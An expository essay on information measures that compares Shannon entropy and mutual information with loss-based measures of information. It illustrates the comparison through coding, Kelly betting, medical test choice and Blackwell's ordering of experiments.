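# Is Shannon information the only sensible measure of information for learning and inference?

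## Shannon's measure and the question it raises

Information theory is the mathematics of storing and transmitting messages. The American mathematician Claude Shannon founded it at Bell Laboratories with his article *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Its central formula measures, in bits, how much information a source of messages produces. Engineers use the formula to calculate how far a file can be compressed and how fast a line can carry data. Statisticians, psychologists and machine learning researchers use it to measure how much someone learns from a piece of evidence.

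People disagree about whether Shannon's measure is the right one for learning and inference. Monists hold that it is the only defensible measure for these purposes. Pluralists hold that how informative something is depends on who will use it and for what, so different tasks need different measures.

### Why Shannon left meaning out

Shannon addressed the practical problem of getting a machine in one place to reproduce, exactly or nearly, a message that a person selects in another. The message may be a love letter or a stock price, but Shannon set its meaning aside because the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer builds the line before anyone knows which messages it will carry, so it has to work for every message a sender might pick. Its design depends on how many messages are possible and how often each one occurs.

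Shannon used the logarithm of N to measure the information produced when a source picks one of N equally likely messages, as Ralph Hartley of Bell Laboratories had done twenty years earlier. Logarithms make information add up as engineers expect. Two punched cards hold twice as much information as one, although the number of possible patterns is squared. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and a two-position switch stores one bit.

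By Shannon's measure, a report that settles a fair coin toss carries one bit, and so does a report that settles whether a tumour is malignant when the odds are even. Treating the two reports as equal is no problem for a telephone company, but it might be for a patient deciding which test to take.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Messages are seldom equally likely, so Shannon needed a more general formula. Give an outcome of probability p the number log(1/p), which is small for what everyone expected and large for a surprise. Entropy is the average of that number over all the outcomes:

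H = Σ p log(1/p)

Each face of a fair coin has the value log₂ 2, or 1 bit, so the coin's entropy is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has the value 0.152 bits and tails 3.322 bits, and the entropy is their weighted average, 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.469 bits. A coin with two heads has entropy zero. For two outcomes, entropy is greatest at even odds, where the outcome is hardest to guess. Shannon also derived the formula from a few axioms, but he called them "in no way necessary for the present theory" and justified the formula by its usefulness for coding.

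Mutual information is the average drop in the entropy of one quantity when someone observes another. Suppose someone draws one of the two coins blindly from a bag and tosses it once to learn which coin it is. Before the toss the two coins are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. Heads has probability 0.7 and raises the chance that the coin is the biased one to 0.643, which leaves an entropy of 0.940 bits. Tails has probability 0.3 and lowers that chance to 0.167, which leaves 0.650 bits. The average entropy after the toss is 0.853 bits, so the mutual information between the toss and the identity of the coin is 0.147 bits.

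Shannon proved that this average drop is never negative, but a single observation can increase entropy. Suppose the bag holds nine fair coins and one biased one. Before flipping the coin, the person who drew it is 90% sure that it is fair, and the entropy is 0.469 bits. Seeing heads raises the probability that the coin is biased from one in ten to one in six, which increases the entropy to 0.650 bits.

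The third quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), compares two sets of probabilities for the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. With the biased coin as P and the fair coin as Q, it is 0.531 bits. Swapping the coins gives 0.737 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the average divergence of the probabilities after an observation from the probabilities before it. In the two-coin bag, the divergence is 0.060 bits after heads and 0.350 bits after tails, and the weighted average is again 0.147 bits.

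### Evidence for someone with a decision to make

Nothing so far mentions what the drawer of the coin wants to do. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, starts there. An experiment, as van Rooyen defines it in *On Experiments* (2025), is a rule that assigns to each possible state of the world a probability for each result. The coin toss is an experiment with two states, fair and biased, and two results. A loss is a number L(s, a) for how bad action a turns out to be when the state is s. A person who holds probabilities P over the states, and acts on them, will choose the action with the lowest expected loss, and that lowest value is the Bayes risk:

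G(P) = the minimum, over actions a, of Σ P(s) L(s, a)

The Bayes risk is low when the probabilities make the right action obvious and high when they leave the choice unclear, so it behaves like a measure of uncertainty. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) calls it the generalised entropy associated with the loss. Every loss has a generalised entropy. For example, if the task is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, the generalised entropy is the variance.

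Three losses matter most for what follows. Zero-one loss applies to a single guess and is 0 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. Its generalised entropy is one minus the probability of the most likely state. The Brier loss, which comes from weather forecasting, applies to a set of announced probabilities. It is the squared distance between those probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others, and its generalised entropy is 1 − Σ p². Log loss also applies to announced probabilities and is log(1/q), where q is the probability given to the true state.

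Loss-based information is then the amount by which an experiment can be expected to lower the Bayes risk. The prior is the set of probabilities before the observation, the posterior the set after it:

information = G(prior) − the average of G(posterior) over the possible observations

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the quantity to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who introduced it in 1962 under the name statistical information.

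Shannon's measure drops out when the loss is log loss. Suppose a forecaster believes P and announces Q. The expected loss splits into two parts:

Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The forecaster controls only the second part, which is never negative and is zero when Q equals P. So the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe, and the Bayes risk is H(P), the Shannon entropy. Substituting H for G in the formula for loss-based information gives the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior, which is mutual information.

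The table shows one toss from the two-coin bag under each loss. The last column gives the information when the drawer does not see the toss and relies on a friend's report, which is wrong one time in ten.

| Loss | Risk before the toss | After heads | After tails | Average after the toss | Information | Information from the friend's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.650 | 0.853 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
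| Zero-one loss | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Brier loss | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.278 | 0.405 | 0.095 | 0.057 |

The rows are in different units, so 0.200 and 0.147 can't be compared. The ten-coin bag gives a clearer contrast. The drawer should guess "fair" before the toss and after either result, and will be wrong one time in ten on average with or without the toss. The toss therefore carries no information under zero-one loss, although its mutual information with the identity of the coin is 0.048 bits.

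Every figure in the last column is lower than its neighbour, which reflects a general rule. By the data processing inequality, no processing of the evidence can raise its mutual information with the quantity of interest. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, gives the general form, which covers any loss: adding noise to an experiment cannot lower its Bayes risk. This is because someone who saw the toss could scramble the result at the same rate as the friend and then follow whatever rule the drawer would use. The eyewitness can therefore do at least as well as the drawer.

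The inequality holds for all losses, so it cannot be a reason to prefer Shannon's. The statistician David Blackwell showed that one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is the first with noise added. In that case, all the loss-based measures agree on which experiment is better, apart from ties, but they can disagree when neither is a noisy copy of the other.

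Van Rooyen adds a case in which the value of an experiment depends on the decision rules a person may use, even with the loss held fixed. Two experiments report a yes-or-no label about people from two groups. One has the same error rate for both groups. The other is perfect for one group and has twice the first experiment's error rate for the other. Each report gives the same probabilities for the label in both experiments, so an unrestricted user finds them equally good. Equalised odds is a fairness constraint that requires predictions to err at the same rates in both groups. The only rules that satisfy it in the second experiment ignore the data, so that experiment becomes no more useful than having no data.

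### What Shannon said about using his measure elsewhere

Psychologists, linguists, biologists and economists took up the new theory within a few years, and Shannon was somewhat uneasy about this. *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?* (Kline, 2004) recounts that at a 1951 cybernetics conference he said the word "information" was perhaps "causing more trouble in this connection than it is worth", though he couldn't think of a better one. His colleague Robert Fano later recalled that neither of them liked the name "information theory", because the subject was the transmission of information, though Kline points out that Shannon used the name himself in the titles of early talks.

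Pluralists like to quote a caution from Shannon's short note *The lattice theory of information* (1953). He observed that writers had given the word "information" many meanings, several of which would probably prove useful, and that it was "hardly to be expected that a single concept of information" would serve every application of the field. He was writing about communication problems with several sources active at once, such as a line on which the receiver can send signals back to the transmitter, and not about inference.

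Two independent coin tosses have the same entropy, one bit each, yet a person who knows the first knows nothing about the second. Entropy therefore measures the amount of information without identifying which information it is. Shannon wrote in his note that H "can hardly be said to represent the actual information", as quoted in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022). He proposed treating two variables as the same information when each is a function of the other, and ranking one above another when the second is a function of the first. Delsol, Rioul and colleagues (2023) work out this proposal in full in *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction*. The ranking is partial, since neither of two independent tosses ranks above the other. Blackwell's ordering of experiments is partial in much the same way, but it ranks one experiment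 above another when the second is a noisy copy of the first.

In 1956 Shannon published a one-page editorial, "The Bandwagon", in reply to the chairman of the radio engineers' group on information theory, who had asked in print whether its members should branch out into management, biology and psychology. *TMI*, a chapter of a Shannon biography, reproduces much of the editorial. Shannon wrote that the theory was "certainly no panacea" and that its basic results pointed "in a very specific direction" that need not suit psychology or economics. But he also believed many of its concepts would prove useful in those fields, once people had gone through "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification".

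*Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) reprints someone's memory of a private conversation in 1961, in which Shannon was harsher and called applications outside communication suspect. The editorial is better evidence because it contains his own considered words, and it does not clearly favour either side. He asked for proof case by case, but he did not propose a rival measure for learning from data or say that his own was the right one.

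### Three claims that go by the name of pluralism

Part of the argument about "information" is over what the word means. Warren Weaver, who introduced Shannon's work to social scientists in 1949, separated the technical problem of transmitting symbols from the problems of what they mean and how they affect conduct. Shannon's theory deals with the technical problem. In 1953 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap built a theory of semantic information in which a statement has more content the more possibilities it rules out. Luciano Floridi added a requirement of truth, defining semantic information as well-formed, meaningful and truthful data. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, a driver with a flat battery tells the mechanic that her husband left the lights on, when she did it herself. By Floridi's definition she has not informed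 the mechanic of the cause, but Shannon's measure applies to her sentence whether or not it is true. Few people on either side would deny that the word has several senses. A monist can leave questions of meaning to philosophers and still hold that one measure is right for the evidence in a dataset.

Shannon's mathematics also admits several interpretations. *What is Shannon information?* (Lombardi, Holik and Vanni 2014) argues that competing views of Shannon information interpret a single formal concept and need not be rivals. *A Pluralist View about Information* (Lombardi, Fortin and Vanni 2015) gives an example. A device in the middle of a tube fires a particle towards one end or the other, and a detector sits at the right-hand end. If the detector stays silent, the particle went left. Someone who takes information to be whatever yields knowledge would say there is a channel between the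 two ends, because the silence on the right tells us what happened on the left. Someone who takes information to be a physical quantity carried by signals would say that nothing passed between the ends, because no signal travelled from left to right. Both can use the same probabilities and compute the same number of bits. They differ only about what that number represents, so someone who accepts only one measure of information can also accept this pluralism.

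Monists and pluralists about learning and inference disagree over whether inference needs several measures of information, which give different numbers and sometimes different rankings for the same evidence. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) gives a compact version of the pluralist view, treating measures of information as reductions in risk, where the risk reflects how useful a piece of knowledge is for a particular task. Grünwald and Dawid accept that log loss is clearly appropriate for coding and for certain kinds of gambling, and then ask what to do for other losses.

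Statistics had its own measure of information well before Shannon's 1948 paper. Fisher information, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1920s, measures how strongly the probabilities of the data depend on an unknown parameter, and therefore how precisely the parameter can be estimated from the data. Kline's history suggests that by the 1960s the rival schools had settled their dispute by using Fisher's measure in statistics and Shannon's in communication. That division doesn't settle which measure to use when asking how much can be learned from a dataset.

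The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information* compares the various formal theories to forms of energy, such as heat and motion, with well-defined conversions between them. That would suit a monist, since joules measure every form of energy. The comparison fails for loss-based measures, because bits do not convert to them at a fixed rate. A toss from the two-coin bag gives 0.147 bits and prevents 20 wrong guesses in a hundred, while a toss from the ten-coin bag gives 0.048 bits, about a third as much, and prevents none.

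A monist can accept these figures and reply that saved guesses measure what the evidence is worth to a guesser, while bits measure how much evidence there is, and that only the first should change with the task. A pluralist can answer that bits also measure a saving, the reduction in a forecaster's log loss, so they have no better claim to be neutral than the guesser's errors do. The dispute is about more than which quantity deserves the name "information", because people use such numbers to rank medical tests and choose which question to ask next, and a measure that fits the task badly will make their results measurably worse.

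## Sending messages and placing bets, where Shannon's measure fits exactly

Shannon's measure exactly fits the tasks of sending long messages and repeatedly betting one's winnings. In both, the logarithm follows from the problem itself.

### Three axioms and one formula

Shannon looked for a function H that measures how uncertain an outcome is from the probabilities of the possible outcomes. He set three requirements. H must vary continuously with the probabilities. When all outcomes are equally likely, H must grow with their number. And when a choice has two stages, H for the whole choice must equal H for the first stage plus the average of H for the second, weighted by the probability of reaching each second stage.

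Shannon illustrated the staging rule with three outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A person can draw one of them directly. Or they can toss a fair coin, take the first outcome on heads, and on tails choose between the other two at odds of two to one. The outcomes have the same probabilities either way, so

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + 1/2 × H(2/3, 1/3)

which in bits is 1.459 = 1 + 1/2 × 0.918.

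The proof relies mainly on this rule. A choice among eight equally likely things is the same as three successive choices between two, so H for eight must be three times H for two, and likewise for other powers. Shannon used the growth requirement to show that only the logarithm behaves this way. For unequal probabilities, suppose there are six equally likely cards, three marked A, two marked B and one marked C. Picking a card has an uncertainty of log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits. Picking a letter and then a card with that letter must have the same total uncertainty. The second stage contributes 1/2 × log₂ 3 + 1/3 × log₂ 2, or 1.126 bits, which leaves 1.459 bits for the letter. Continuity extends the argument to irrational probabilities, and the general result is Σ p log(1/p), up to a constant that sets the unit.

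The Brier entropy, 1 − Σ p², fails the staging rule. It gives 0.611 for the three outcomes drawn directly and 0.722 for the two stages. It would pass if the rule weighted the second stage by the square of its probability, 1/4 instead of 1/2. So the theorem depends heavily on the choice of a plain average, and a pluralist can ask why uncertainty in general should add up that way. In communication there is a good answer. Someone who transmits the result of the first stage, and then the result of the second only when there is one, spends on average exactly the sum that the rule describes. Someone whose losses don't accumulate like transmission time has no such reason to accept it. (Chodrow (2019), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, gives a different kind of uniqueness theorem, which singles out log loss by conditions on how to reward forecasts.)

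### Compressing a long message

Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that gives every letter the same length needs two binary digits per letter. Shannon's code uses 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where a letter ends. The codeword for a letter with probability p has log₂(1/p) digits. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), so the code's average length, 1.75 digits per letter, is exactly the entropy.

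Codewords have a whole number of digits, so their average length seldom equals the entropy exactly. The coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, but reporting each toss separately takes one digit per toss. With the best code for pairs of tosses, the average falls to 0.645 digits per toss, and with the best code for threes it falls to 0.533. Shannon proved that the best code for a block of any length averages less than one digit more than the block's entropy, so the excess per toss shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. He also proved that no code can average fewer digits than the entropy.

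The logarithm appears because the probability of a run of tosses is the product of the probabilities of the separate tosses, so its negative logarithm is a sum. Over a long run, by the law of large numbers, the average term of that sum approaches its expected value, which is the entropy. A thousand tosses of the biased coin will nearly always contain about 900 heads, and any one sequence with 900 heads has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹. Nearly all the probability therefore falls on roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and about 469 binary digits are enough to number them.

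At practical lengths, an engineer needs more digits per toss than the entropy, because the number of heads varies from run to run. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the corrections. By its formula, an engineer who lets one block in a hundred fail needs about 534 digits for 1,000 tosses, or 0.534 per toss. For a million tosses the figure is 0.471 per toss. Shannon showed that, as the number of tosses grows, the number of digits per toss tends to the entropy whether the engineer wants to cover half of the probability or 99.9% of it.

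### Half a bit through a noisy line

Shannon measured how much information gets through a noisy line by subtracting the entropy that remains after reception from the entropy of what was sent. In his example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The remaining entropy is 0.081 bits per digit, so the line delivers 919 bits a second. The rate is below 990 because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Counting only the correct digits would credit the line with 500 bits a second even if every received digit were a coin toss and nothing got through. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information between what the sender transmits and what the receiver sees. A line's capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce.

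Now take a line that flips each digit with probability 0.11. If the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, the receiver starts with one bit of uncertainty about each digit. Afterwards the receiver is 89% sure of it, and the remaining entropy is

0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) + 0.89 × log₂(1/0.89) = 0.350 + 0.150 = 0.500

so the capacity is half a bit per use.

The obvious defence against noise is repetition. Sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate from 11% to 3.4%, at a third of the speed. Sending it five times cuts the error rate to 1.1%, at a fifth of the speed. Pushing the error rate towards zero this way also pushes the speed towards zero. Shannon's theorem shows that other methods can avoid this, although he remarked that one would expect it of any method. At any speed below capacity, codes exist that make errors as rare as the sender likes, and above capacity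 none do.

The half bit can be found by counting. In a block of 1,000 digits the noise flips about 110, and about 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns of flips are plausible, so any message can arrive as one of about 2⁵⁰⁰ strings. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings in all, which leaves room for about 2⁵⁰⁰ messages that can't be mistaken for one another. That is 500 bits per block, or half a bit per digit. Shannon proved that codewords picked at random come close to this limit when the blocks are long. His proof didn't provide a usable code, and he warned that near-ideal coding generally requires a long delay at both ends.

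Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, worked out how much the achievable rate falls when blocks are shorter, using this same line as one of their examples. By their approximation, if one block in a thousand may fail, blocks of 1,000 digits carry about 413 bits instead of 500, and blocks must be roughly 3,150 digits long to reach 90% of capacity. Making errors rare isn't always best when the receiver can ask for a failed packet again. For 1,000-bit packets on a half-bit line, they found that the best design lets 1.67% of the blocks fail.

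### Kelly's gambler

In the years after 1948, some engineers chose equipment by its transmission rate even for uses such as radar that involved no coding. John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, thought this unjustified without further argument. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he considered the general remedy of assigning a penalty to each kind of error and comparing average penalties. He set it aside as too general to shed light on communication, and pointed out that the penalties would usually depend on factors outside the channel, so their average would not match Shannon's rate. He looked instead for a real situation in which the rate would arise without anyone assuming it.

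His example was a gambler whose private wire brings the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money, so a winning one-dollar bet returns two dollars. If the wire makes no errors, the gambler should stake everything every time, doubling their capital with each bet.

Suppose instead that the wire is right 89% of the time. Staking everything still gives the highest expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.78 per bet. But one loss wipes the gambler out, and the chance of surviving 100 bets is about nine in a million. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of their capital instead, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over a long series the number of doublings per bet settles at

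G = 0.89 × log₂(1 + f) + 0.11 × log₂(1 − f)

G is greatest when f is 0.89 − 0.11, or 78% of capital. A win then multiplies the capital by 1.78, a loss leaves 22% of it, and G is 0.740 − 0.240, or 0.500. The capital doubles every two bets on average in the long run. This growth rate equals the capacity of the noisy line, half a bit, even though the gambler uses no coding. Kelly showed that this gambler will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction.

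The result holds for any number of outcomes. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should divide their money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign after the tip, whatever the posted odds. The tip then raises the best growth rate by exactly the mutual information between the tip and the outcome. *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling* (2015) derives the same increase for bets with two outcomes.

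A gambler who reinvests their winnings is solving the same problem as a forecaster scored by log loss. Let P be the true probabilities, Q the proportions in which the gambler bets, and R the probabilities implied by the odds. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) gives the growth rate of the gambler's wealth as D(P‖R) − D(P‖Q) when the bookmaker takes no cut. The gambler makes money to the extent that their probabilities are closer to the truth than the bookmaker's. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and is offered even money, can grow their wealth at a rate of 0.531 doublings per toss, which is the divergence of the biased coin from the fair one.

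Kelly said that his logarithm had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. He used it because it "is additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies to it. Capital multiplies from bet to bet, just as probabilities multiply from symbol to symbol in a message, and in both cases the logarithm turns a long product into a sum whose average settles down. Populations also grow by multiplication, and Moffett and Eckford (2021), in *To Code, or Not to Code, at the Racetrack*, suggest that their results on Kelly betting may help explain what information is worth to organisms.

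### Two tips worth half a bit each

A second tipster learns the winner of half the games and names it, but stays silent about the rest. We can call this the patchy tip, and the one that is right 89% of the time the noisy tip. The patchy tip removes one bit of uncertainty half the time and none otherwise, so its mutual information with the result is also half a bit. The Kelly gambler stakes everything when the tipster names a winner and nothing when the tipster is silent. Their capital doubles on half the games, so it grows by half a doubling per game on average, and they value the two tips equally.

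Someone who wants the highest expected profit on a single bet prefers the noisy tip. They stake everything on whichever tip they get. The noisy tip wins 89% of the time, for an average gain of 0.78 of the stake. The patchy tip arrives half the time and then always wins, while bets without a tip gain nothing on average, so its average gain is 0.50. These gains are twice the information each tip carries under zero-one loss, 0.39 and 0.25, because the difference between winning and losing is two stakes.

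This person could still disagree with Kelly's gambler after many bets if they could not reinvest their winnings. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. Even if he bets for years, so that the law of large numbers applies, his gains add instead of multiplying. Kelly advised him to maximise his expected gain on each bet. After 100 weeks he can expect to be $78 up with the noisy tip and $50 up with the patchy one. Shannon's measure is therefore the right one only if the payoffs multiply as well as the bet being repeated many times.

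Even then, Shannon's measure fits only if the gambler cares about the growth rate. Bleuler and colleagues consider gamblers who judge a bet by a power mean of the factor S by which it multiplies their capital, (average of S^β)^(1/β). Gamblers with a larger β are bolder. At β = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, and as β approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which gives Kelly's rule. The table shows the certain multiple of capital that each gambler would value as much as one bet with the tip.

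| Gambler | β | Stake on the noisy tip | Value of the noisy tip | Value of the patchy tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −1 | 48% | 1.230 | 1.333 |
| Kelly's | 0 | 78% | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Bold | 1/2 | 97% | 1.608 | 1.457 |
| Maximises expected capital | 1 | 100% | 1.780 | 1.500 |

Cautious gamblers prefer the patchy tip because it never misleads them, while bold ones prefer the noisy tip because it is always available. When β is not 0, mutual information no longer gives the value of a tip. Bleuler and colleagues show that the value instead depends on a quantity built from the Rényi divergences, a family that has the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a limiting case.

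Playing more rounds doesn't make these gamblers agree, because over N independent bets with reinvestment every value in the table is raised to the Nth power, which leaves each gambler's ranking of the tips unchanged. The argument for Kelly's rule rests on what almost always happens. With the noisy tip, the bold gambler's 97% stake yields only 0.315 doublings per bet in the long run, against 0.500 for Kelly's. The bold gambler's power mean is higher because rare lucky runs pay very large sums. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke. A gambler who accepts that a few lucky runs can make up for many ruined ones is making no mathematical mistake, and Shannon's measure doesn't rank tips for that gambler.

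The two kinds of tip also stop being equally useful when messages have finite length. The counterpart of the patchy tip is a line that delivers half its digits intact and loses the rest, and the receiver can see which are missing. Its capacity is half a bit, the same as that of the line that flips digits. But with blocks of 1,000 digits and one failure allowed in a thousand, the approximation of Polyanskiy and colleagues gives about 451 bits per block for the line that loses digits and 413 for the line that flips them. To reach 90% of capacity, they need blocks of about 950 and 3,150 digits respectively. An engineer who has to send short packets should prefer the line that loses digits, even though the two have the same Shannon capacity.

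The bookmaker's cut has a similar effect on the Kelly gambler. If a winning dollar comes back as $1.80 instead of $2, the patchy tip is worth 0.424 doublings per bet and the noisy one 0.383, by Kelly's formulas for this case. A much weaker tip, right 55% of the time, carries 0.007 bits about the result, but each dollar staked on it returns 99 cents on average, so the gambler should ignore it.

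## Choosing between two medical tests

A patient has either a certain disease or another condition with the same symptoms, and the two are equally likely. The doctor can order one of two tests at the same price. Test A gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever condition the patient has. Test B identifies the condition with certainty in 30% of patients and comes back blank in the rest, whichever condition they have. The tests resemble the noisy and patchy tips, but the doctor has one patient and one decision, so the logarithm can't be justified by payoffs that multiply over a long run.

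### Four losses, two rankings

After test A, the doctor's probability that the patient has the disease is 80% or 20%, each half the time. After test B, it is 100% in 15% of cases, 0% in another 15%, and still 50% in the remaining 70%.

Under log loss the doctor starts with a risk of 1 bit. Test A leaves an average risk of 0.722 bits and test B leaves 0.7 × 1 = 0.700 bits, so A provides 0.278 bits of information and B provides 0.300.

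Suppose the doctor reports a probability of disease and the loss is the squared error, which is half the Brier loss defined earlier because that loss adds the errors for both states. The risk is the variance p(1 − p), which starts at 0.25. Test A lowers it to 0.160 and test B to 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175, so A now does better.

If the doctor only has to name the condition, the chance of error without a test is 0.50. Test A cuts it to 0.20. Test B cuts it to 0.35, because the doctor has to guess when the result is blank and half of those guesses are wrong. Test A therefore reduces the chance of error by 0.30, twice as much as test B.

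Finally, suppose each condition has its own drug. The right drug gains 1, the wrong one loses 9, and the doctor may prescribe neither. Without a test, the doctor should prescribe neither. After a result from A, prescribing the drug for the more likely condition gains 0.8 × 1 and loses 0.2 × 9, an average loss of 1, so the doctor still prescribes nothing and A is worthless here. After B, the doctor prescribes the right drug for the 30% of patients whose condition is certain, for an average gain of 0.30 per patient tested.

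| Loss | Perfect test | Test A | Test B | A as a share of perfect | B as a share of perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0.300 | 28% | 30% |
| Squared error | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 36% | 30% |
| Zero-one loss | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 60% | 30% |
| Drug that costs 9 if wrong | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0% | 30% |

The last two columns make the rows comparable even though they are in different units. Test B reveals the correct diagnosis for 30% of patients and provides no information about the rest, so it has 30% of the value of a perfect test, whatever the loss. This makes it a common standard for comparison. By Shannon's measure, test A is as good as learning the correct diagnosis for 28% of patients. For a doctor who must name the condition, it is as good as learning the diagnosis for 60% of them, and for a doctor with the dangerous drug, it has no value.

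Which test is better can change even within one kind of decision. Suppose only the disease has a drug, which gives a benefit of 1 to a patient who has the disease and a harm of c to a patient who doesn't. When c is at least 1, B is worth 0.15, because the doctor treats only the patients who certainly have the disease. A is worth 0.30 when c is 1, 0.20 when c is 2, 0.15 when c is 2.5, and nothing when c is 4 or more. When c is below 1, an untested patient should get the drug, and the tests help by sparing people who don't need it. The tests are worth the same when c is 0.4, and B is worth more below that. A provides 0.278 bits and B provides 0.300, whatever the value of c.

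A slightly better version of A, right 82% of the time, provides 0.320 bits of Shannon information, more than B. It is still useless to the doctor who loses 9 by prescribing the drug wrongly, because that doctor needs to be more than 90% sure before prescribing.

### When one test is better for everyone

Some comparisons between tests do not depend on the loss. DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* gives an example in which an observation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3 in one state, and anywhere between 1 and 4 in the other. A value below 1 or above 3 reveals the state, which happens one time in three, and a value in between gives no evidence either way. A second observer is told only whether the value was above 2. That observer learns something every time and can name the right state two times in three. But the person who saw the value itself can always work out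 what the second observer was told, so they are at least as well off in every decision.

A doctor can do the same with test B by replacing each blank with a coin toss, which produces a test that is right 65% of the time. If a test revealed the truth in 60% of patients, the same coin tosses would turn it into an exact copy of test A, so everyone should prefer that test to A. Economists call this deliberate adding of noise garbling.

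By Blackwell's theorem, garbling is the only way to get such unanimity. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman the idea that one experiment is more informative than another if every pattern of losses attainable with the second is attainable with the first. He proved that an experiment is more informative in this sense if it can simulate the other by adding noise. He proved the converse only for two states, which is enough for the two tests, and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Charles Stein with proving it for experiments with finitely many results, and gave a new proof without that restriction.

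The converse is less obvious. Suppose no amount of noise turns A into B. Treat B's three possible results (disease, other condition, blank) as three actions. Every way of processing a result from A is then a rule for choosing among these actions. Tossing a coin to decide between two rules gives another rule, so the rules available to a doctor with test A form a convex set, one without dents or holes. B is a point outside that set, so a flat boundary separates the two. The boundary's coefficients give a payoff for each action under each condition, and with those payoffs a doctor who follows B's result does better than any doctor who has only A. For these two tests, one such set of payoffs is the one in the drug problem, with 1 for naming the right condition, −9 for naming the wrong one and 0 for a blank.

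Neither test can simulate the other. A can't simulate B because B never gives a false positive. A gives positive results both to patients with the disease and to patients without it, so a doctor using A who ever announces "disease" will sometimes announce it for a patient who doesn't have it. B can't simulate A because A is right 80% of the time, and a doctor using B can't be right more than 65% of the time.

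Blackwell noted in a 1953 article that, when there are two states, the tests can also be compared by their two kinds of error. A doctor who accepts no false alarms catches 30% of diseased patients with B and none with A. A doctor who accepts false alarms in 20% of patients without the disease catches 80% of diseased patients with A, and 50% with B by treating two in seven blank results as positive. B catches more when the accepted false-alarm rate is below 10% or above 60%, and A catches more in between. One test is better for everyone only if it catches at least as many diseased patients at every false-alarm rate.

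Blackwell's order is therefore partial, and it leaves some ordinary experiments unranked. In an example based on one of his, 10% of people carry a gene and 30% have a disease. Researchers want to know whether the two are independent, so that 3% of people have both, or linked, so that 6% do. They can sample carriers or non-carriers and check for the disease, or sample people with or without the disease and check for the gene. If independence and linkage start out equally likely, testing one carrier moves the probability of independence to 33% or 64%, depending on the result. Testing one person with the disease moves it to 33% or 53%, one without the disease to 49% or 64%, and one non-carrier to 49% or 53%. For two states and yes-or-no results, an experiment whose range contains another's is at least as good for every purpose. Carriers are therefore the best group to sample and non-carriers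 the worst, whatever the study is for. Between people with the disease and people without it, neither choice is better for every purpose.

### DeGroot's argument and Howard's

DeGroot took a pluralist view in 1962, counting any concave function of a person's probabilities as a measure of uncertainty. Such a function never rises on average when evidence arrives. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a set of lecture notes, connects his result to Blackwell's. One experiment can simulate another exactly when, under every such function, it leaves no more expected uncertainty than the other does. Blackwell's order therefore consists of the rankings on which all these measures agree. For other pairs of experiments, the ranking depends on the function chosen.

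Some writers had separated measures of information that use only a person's probabilities from measures that also use their utilities, that is, how much they value each outcome. In a later paper, DeGroot thought this distinction was not clear cut. Entropy seems to need only probabilities, but so do the variance and the probability of the most likely state. Each of the three corresponds to a particular task, so choosing one of them is, in his words, "tantamount to the choice of a utility function".

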